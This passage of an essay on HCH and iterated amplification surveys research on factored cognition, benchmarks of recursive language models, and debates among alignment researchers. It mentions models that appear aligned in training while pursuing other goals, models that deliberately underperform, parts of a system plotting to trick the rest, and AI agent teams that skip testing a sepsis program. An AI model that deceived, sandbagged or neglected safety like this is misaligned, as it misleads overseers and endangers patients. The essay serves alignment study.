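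In the task of finding distances, the questions are *not* well-founded. When asked for the first step on the shortest route from *x* to *y*, the expert begins by asking X the same question. It then gets a second suggestion, sometimes a random neighbor of *x*, and asks X which of the two is closer to the destination. These comparisons keep a good first step and eventually replace a bad one. So the loop can sometimes find the right fixed point even when questions refer back to themselves, provided the expert can improve on the answers it gets.

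The main limitation is that the "human" was a short program written for each task. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. They also had to ensure that the training questions included all the sub-questions the "human" would ask, which is much harder when nobody knows those sub-questions in advance.

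They describe the ideal outcome as a model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H", which is HCH. When H is a correct program, this team gives correct answers by design. The experiment therefore tested whether training can get close to the limit, but not whether the limit is any good when H is a person. Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary in OpenAI's announcement, *Amplifying AI training*, and expected later versions to include feedback from humans.

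### HCH as a reference point

Later authors used HCH to ask whether iterated amplification would aim at the right thing even if training worked perfectly. Zhu wrote in an FAQ that we should expect the trained assistants to think in roughly the ways HCH would approve of. In this picture, each box in the tree holds a cautious AI assistant instead of a human. Zhu admitted still being confused about what it means for HCH to approve of an AI's thinking, and what that approval implies about the AI's abilities.

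Hubinger gave HCH a more exact role in his 2020 survey. He judged each proposal for building safe AI by whether its training objective is one we would want a model to pursue (outer alignment), whether the trained model really pursues it (inner alignment), whether the training is affordable, and whether the resulting system is useful enough. In imitative amplification, the model learns to imitate a human who is consulting it, and this objective leads to HCH in the limit. The method's outer alignment therefore depends on whether HCH is aligned, and its usefulness depends on what HCH can do, including whether a tree of people can reproduce flashes of insight.

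Hubinger was hopeful because HCH consists entirely of humans, and we can control what they do. If all the optimization comes from them, and not from ideas that spread through the tree because they are catchy, it should be possible to make HCH safe. Inner alignment would still be a problem, because a model might learn to look like HCH during training while pursuing something else. Hubinger therefore added regular inspections by a human working with an earlier version of the model. The human and the earlier model could check, for example, whether the current model chooses outputs for their closeness to HCH's or for their effects on the world.

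In 2023 Christiano commented that Jan Leike's way of making recursive reward modeling safe "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH", but on claims about offense and defense between teams of weak agents and strong agents. In recursive reward modeling, which Leike favored, people train AI assistants by rating their work and then use those assistants to help rate more advanced AIs. OpenAI had just announced Superalignment, a four-year project to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, and Leike, who co-led it, was answering questions about it on LessWrong.

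Leike took the question to be whether a smart AI could sneak something harmful, such as code, past a motivated person who has the help of a similarly smart AI. If it can't, the person can reject the code, whether or not a vast tree of people would reach wise conclusions. Christiano added that he wasn't sure of Leike's overall position. He also thought it unlikely that either debate or iterated amplification would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, though he considered breaking tasks into parts a core element of the default approach at all the leading labs.

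Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly mention iterated amplification as one of several methods for overseeing AI, cite the 2018 experiment for it, and describe it without reference to HCH. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists it alongside debate and other protocols. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups it with recursive reward modeling as a way to split hard evaluations into parts that people can supervise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) presents it as a way to build a training signal from the answers to easier sub-questions. None of these descriptions requires an infinite tree or a view about what such a tree would conclude.

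*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also addresses outer alignment, but by bounding errors instead of using an ideal like HCH. It argues that correct rewards, together with guarantees that the model explores enough during training, put an upper bound on the share of the model's outputs that are misaligned. This holds only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training. Such a bound would apply to the system people use, whereas convergence to HCH doesn't establish how far a real model is from HCH.

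People on LessWrong still discuss HCH by name, including whether it could ever have worked. Published research still addresses the more practical part of that question. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it remains open which tasks people can usefully break into parts and how to ensure the parts still serve the purpose of the oversight.

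## Would HCH be capable, and would its answers deserve trust?

We can accept HCH's answers as a person's enlightened judgment only if we believe that hard thinking can be split into short pieces (a claim researchers call "factored cognition"), that the combined result will be well-intentioned if each piece is done with good intentions, and that the person would endorse this result after long thought.

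### Can hard thinking be split up?

In 2018 cousin_it asked, in a comment on Christiano's post, what the hardest problem was that HCH could solve with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Counting the person at the top as the first level, that is about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or 3 million person-years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

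The tree certainly has enough labor. Newton began working on calculus about 250 years before Einstein completed general relativity, and 3 million person-years would keep 12,000 people busy throughout. But cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level of the tree. Christiano didn't reply. Anyone in the tree who needs calculus has to learn it in the morning from something another copy wrote, then use it that afternoon before disappearing.

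*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) had raised the same difficulty a few months earlier. Yudkowsky imagines copies of an agent that starts the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it. The agents could carry out a program for a smarter mind step by step, as Hugh does in Hubinger's proofs, but each would then be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine", with both the intelligence and the goals in the program.

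Christiano wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running experiments. In the comments he asked a skeptic whether 100,000 scientists, working for a week each in turn, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The skeptic thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week. Each scientist first has to absorb what the others have found. If that takes two days, a scientist with a week has five days left for new work, while one with ten minutes never gets to start.

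Christiano answered that nobody needs to absorb the whole theory. One person can be responsible for constraint A and another for constraint B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies A and B" without knowing the details of either. Instead of relying on a flash of insight, HCH could search through many candidate ideas and check each one. But people would then have to check ideas that none of them fully understands, which is possible only if the checking can also be split among them.

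John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks ordinary companies already show how badly an arrangement like HCH works. In a 2022 post that he described as a deliberately one-sided rant, he compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. In one of his examples, a business owner who needs a contract knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract. People have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to close this gap, and they haven't. An engineer who replied to him said that the ten people on a project all needed overlapping knowledge, because the best fix for a problem with a laser might be to change the algorithm, and that using a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have ruined the project.

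Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that copies of one person would have less office politics. They could also develop an elaborate method of working together once and then all use it, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted the second point but said that if HCH depends on such a method, people should be testing it now. He also accepted that some work splits well, as on a production line, but HCH needs nearly *all* work to split well, because one part that doesn't can spoil the final answer.

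### Tests on people and language models

Ought tried splitting work among people in its relay programming experiments, where programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each had only a few minutes and left notes for the next in a shared document. Wentworth heard from a participant that people spent their turns catching up and repeated each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Shah had predicted something very similar before the first game. This is evidence against short shifts, but HCH differs from a relay because it gives each person a smaller problem instead of passing along the whole one.

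Another of Ought's experiments was closer to HCH. The researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review. Participants exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with just a few steps.

Researchers can now build such trees with language models instead of people. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model can call itself with a question. The new call receives only that question and returns only its answer, as in weak HCH.

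In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built something closer to strong HCH. They store a long text outside the model. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and can send passages to helpers without reading them first, much as Hugh does with pointers. At depth 0 the model has no helpers. At depth 1 it has helpers that can't call helpers of their own, and each further depth adds a level. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5.

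| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Answering research questions from 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| Labeling entries in a long list and combining the labels | 44 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |

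On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement comes from handling the text through code, before the model has any helpers. Extra levels help steadily only in the search for pairs, which splits into a huge number of small, similar jobs. The helpers ran on the smaller GPT-5-mini, so they weren't copies of the model that called them.

Other tests were less favorable to recursion. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), the model DeepSeek v3.2 always found a phrase hidden in a long text when it worked alone, but only 85% of the time with one level of helpers and 70% with two. Its score on the labeling task rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level of helpers, then fell to 33.7 with two. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's score on the questions about code rose from 20 to 53.8 without any helpers, and only to 59.8 with them.

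Some of this weakness may come from lack of practice. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of working recursively, its scores rose by a median of 28%. In any case, these tasks mostly involve finding and combining information in a text. None requires a new concept that takes months to learn, so they provide little evidence about getting from arithmetic to general relativity.

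Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this approach fails at new concepts. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he says AIs made by iterated amplification would matter about as much to the problem of superintelligence as search engines do. He gives part of his reasoning in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Studying linear algebra for months changes a person's brain, and sentences that were gibberish at the start begin to make sense. A model trained to imitate people has fixed weights once training ends. It can write notes for later use, but its ability to interpret them doesn't improve, so they help no more than a textbook would.

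Byrnes suggests training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it the textbooks and asking it to extend the subject. He predicts it would fail, though he knew of nobody who had tried. One commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and that reasoning in writing lets it take many more steps than it can at once. Another commenter suspected that this kind of skepticism would also rule out things models have already done, since GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

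Byrnes's argument is about trained imitators, whereas the Hughs in HCH are perfect copies who do learn during their day. But each new Hugh starts from the same brain, so HCH has a similar problem with any idea that takes longer than a day to grasp. Giving each Hugh a month would help, but according to Yudkowsky, Christiano had settled on a day because months of work per example would produce too little training data.

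### Do well-meaning people add up to a well-meaning whole?

The best reason to trust HCH is that it consists entirely of copies of someone we already trust. Even Yudkowsky said he was "pretty much okay" with handing someone like Christiano the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back. An exact imitation of such a person would be just as trustworthy.

Yudkowsky objects that a system built from trustworthy parts may not be trustworthy itself. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following rules for manipulating symbols. Because he doesn't know what the replies mean, Yudkowsky says, he can't even express his own taste in restaurant orders. Similarly, if no single Hugh understands the plan the tree is producing, it's hard to see how Hugh's good intentions could shape it.

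Christiano replied that he thinks systems become misaligned because something inside them selects for the wrong thing, and that he hopes to combine people without introducing any such pressure. He said he wasn't relying on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He listed some pressures that might appear anyway: the copies' deliberate searches for good solutions, competition between ideas that spread from person to person, and harmful goal-seeking that Hugh falls into by chance or in unusual situations. He said he was struggling with these but saw plausible ways to deal with them.

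A bad idea could spread through the tree by being persuasive. Suppose one Hugh in a million ignores his question and replies, "The person at the top urgently needs to know X", with an argument for X. In the ten-level tree this happens about 1,100 times. Most of these messages go no further, because the Hugh who receives one wanted something else. The most persuasive ones move up a level and compete with each other, and this repeats at each level. Any message that reaches the top has therefore been selected for persuasiveness, whether or not it is true. Wentworth, who described this process, points out that it works even if everyone means well. People also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more convincing.

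Hugh could ask several copies to check X without telling them why. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the people in the tree could also run experiments. He expected copies of himself to watch out for catchy ideas, but distrusted this expectation because most people probably think the same about themselves.

Good intentions can even cause the trouble. In 2018 the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined being one of the humans lower down and not trusting those above him to use his answer wisely. He might then word it to push them towards what he thinks is right, and might consider this his duty.

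Christiano's 2019 post *Towards formalizing universality* describes a property that would protect HCH from such schemes. Roughly, a system is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation. Suppose that part of the tree has begun pursuing its own goal and plans to trick the rest. A universal HCH would know whatever that part knows, including the plan, so we wouldn't expect the trick to succeed. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal.

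Nobody has shown that HCH would be safe. Christiano is hopeful because a process can't plot without thinking, and HCH can inspect that thinking if the work of understanding it can be split up. HCH's safety therefore depends on factored cognition as much as its ability does. For example, a tree that can't master calculus can't detect a plot that relies on it.

Experiments with AI agents show a simpler way for a group to go wrong. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that all ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals. The agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose.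 In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

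Diffusion of responsibility was the main explanation for the gap on the sepsis task. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they noticed fewer missed cases, and they were less likely to fix the problems they did notice. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap, though on the news task they mattered consistently for only one model. Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it.

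In HCH, too, one person splits up a task and copies of him each get one piece. The agents in the study could look at the whole program but often didn't test it, while a Hugh in weak HCH can't look at the whole. Nor can any copy take charge of the others' work, although Ought's idea of giving workers a pointer to the entire tree would bring strong HCH closer to this. But every answer in HCH goes to a Hugh who asked for it and has to use it. A careful Hugh who knew about this study could also attach a safety specification to every question and have a copy test each combined answer. The study tested only Claude models, on tasks that set safety against other goals. It is good evidence that shared good intentions aren't enough, but weaker evidence that copies of a careful person would fail.

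### Would Hugh endorse the answer after long thought?

People often describe HCH as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2018 summary of iterated amplification, gives the example of choosing where to buy a house. With enough time, she could visit every neighborhood in hundreds of cities and judge each one on features such as safety, price and things to do. With many copies of herself, she should get much the same result by having a separate copy judge each feature of each neighborhood, having others combine these judgments, and running a tournament between neighborhoods.

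This works because the decision is made up of many small judgments that hardly affect each other. But a person who visited a thousand neighborhoods might discover that quiet streets matter to them more than price, and would then see the earlier neighborhoods differently. A copy in HCH can report such a discovery, but the Hugh who reads the report hasn't had the experience behind it. The advantage is that he also hasn't spent centuries reflecting, which Christiano worried could make a person strange. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time. He expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face.

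Yudkowsky's own ideal, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It covers all of humanity, whereas HCH starts from one person. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, points out that HCH is more concrete, because it specifies who does what. Extrapolated volition has the properties we want by definition, but the definition gives no method for working out what that volition is. With HCH, we have to argue that the procedure has those properties.

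Wei Dai, a longtime critic of Christiano's approach, doubts that HCH is a good target. In 2023, replying to Christiano's remark that Leike's plan didn't depend on HCH being good, he asked for recent arguments for HCH and said he had found few. He then asked how future historians would explain why HCH was a good target even though human reasoning is very unreliable.

Dai's examples included people's general overconfidence and the views of professional decision theorists on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, you can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. Most decision theorists would take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, although people who take only the closed box end up richer. Dai considers this a mistake by the people who have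 studied the question most. Many philosophers would say that taking both is correct, so the example won't convince everyone. But if Hugh has a blind spot, a billion copies of him have it too, and none of them can act as the outside critic who might have changed his mind.

In an earlier discussion, Shah had argued that safety requires something like the claim that a large team of non-experts can be as capable as an expert, which is weaker than the claim that HCH can match a human thinking for a long time. If such a team can match the AI it is judging, it can tell whether the AI's plan is good without needing the conclusions a human would reach after ten thousand years of reflection.

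This may be enough for questions such as whether code contains a security flaw, because experts can find the flaw and others can confirm it. It doesn't answer Dai's worry about philosophy and values, where experts may be wrong and there is no agreed way to check. For example, a team that matched most decision theorists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The weaker claim could therefore justify using large teams to supervise AI, but not treating their answers as anyone's enlightened judgment.
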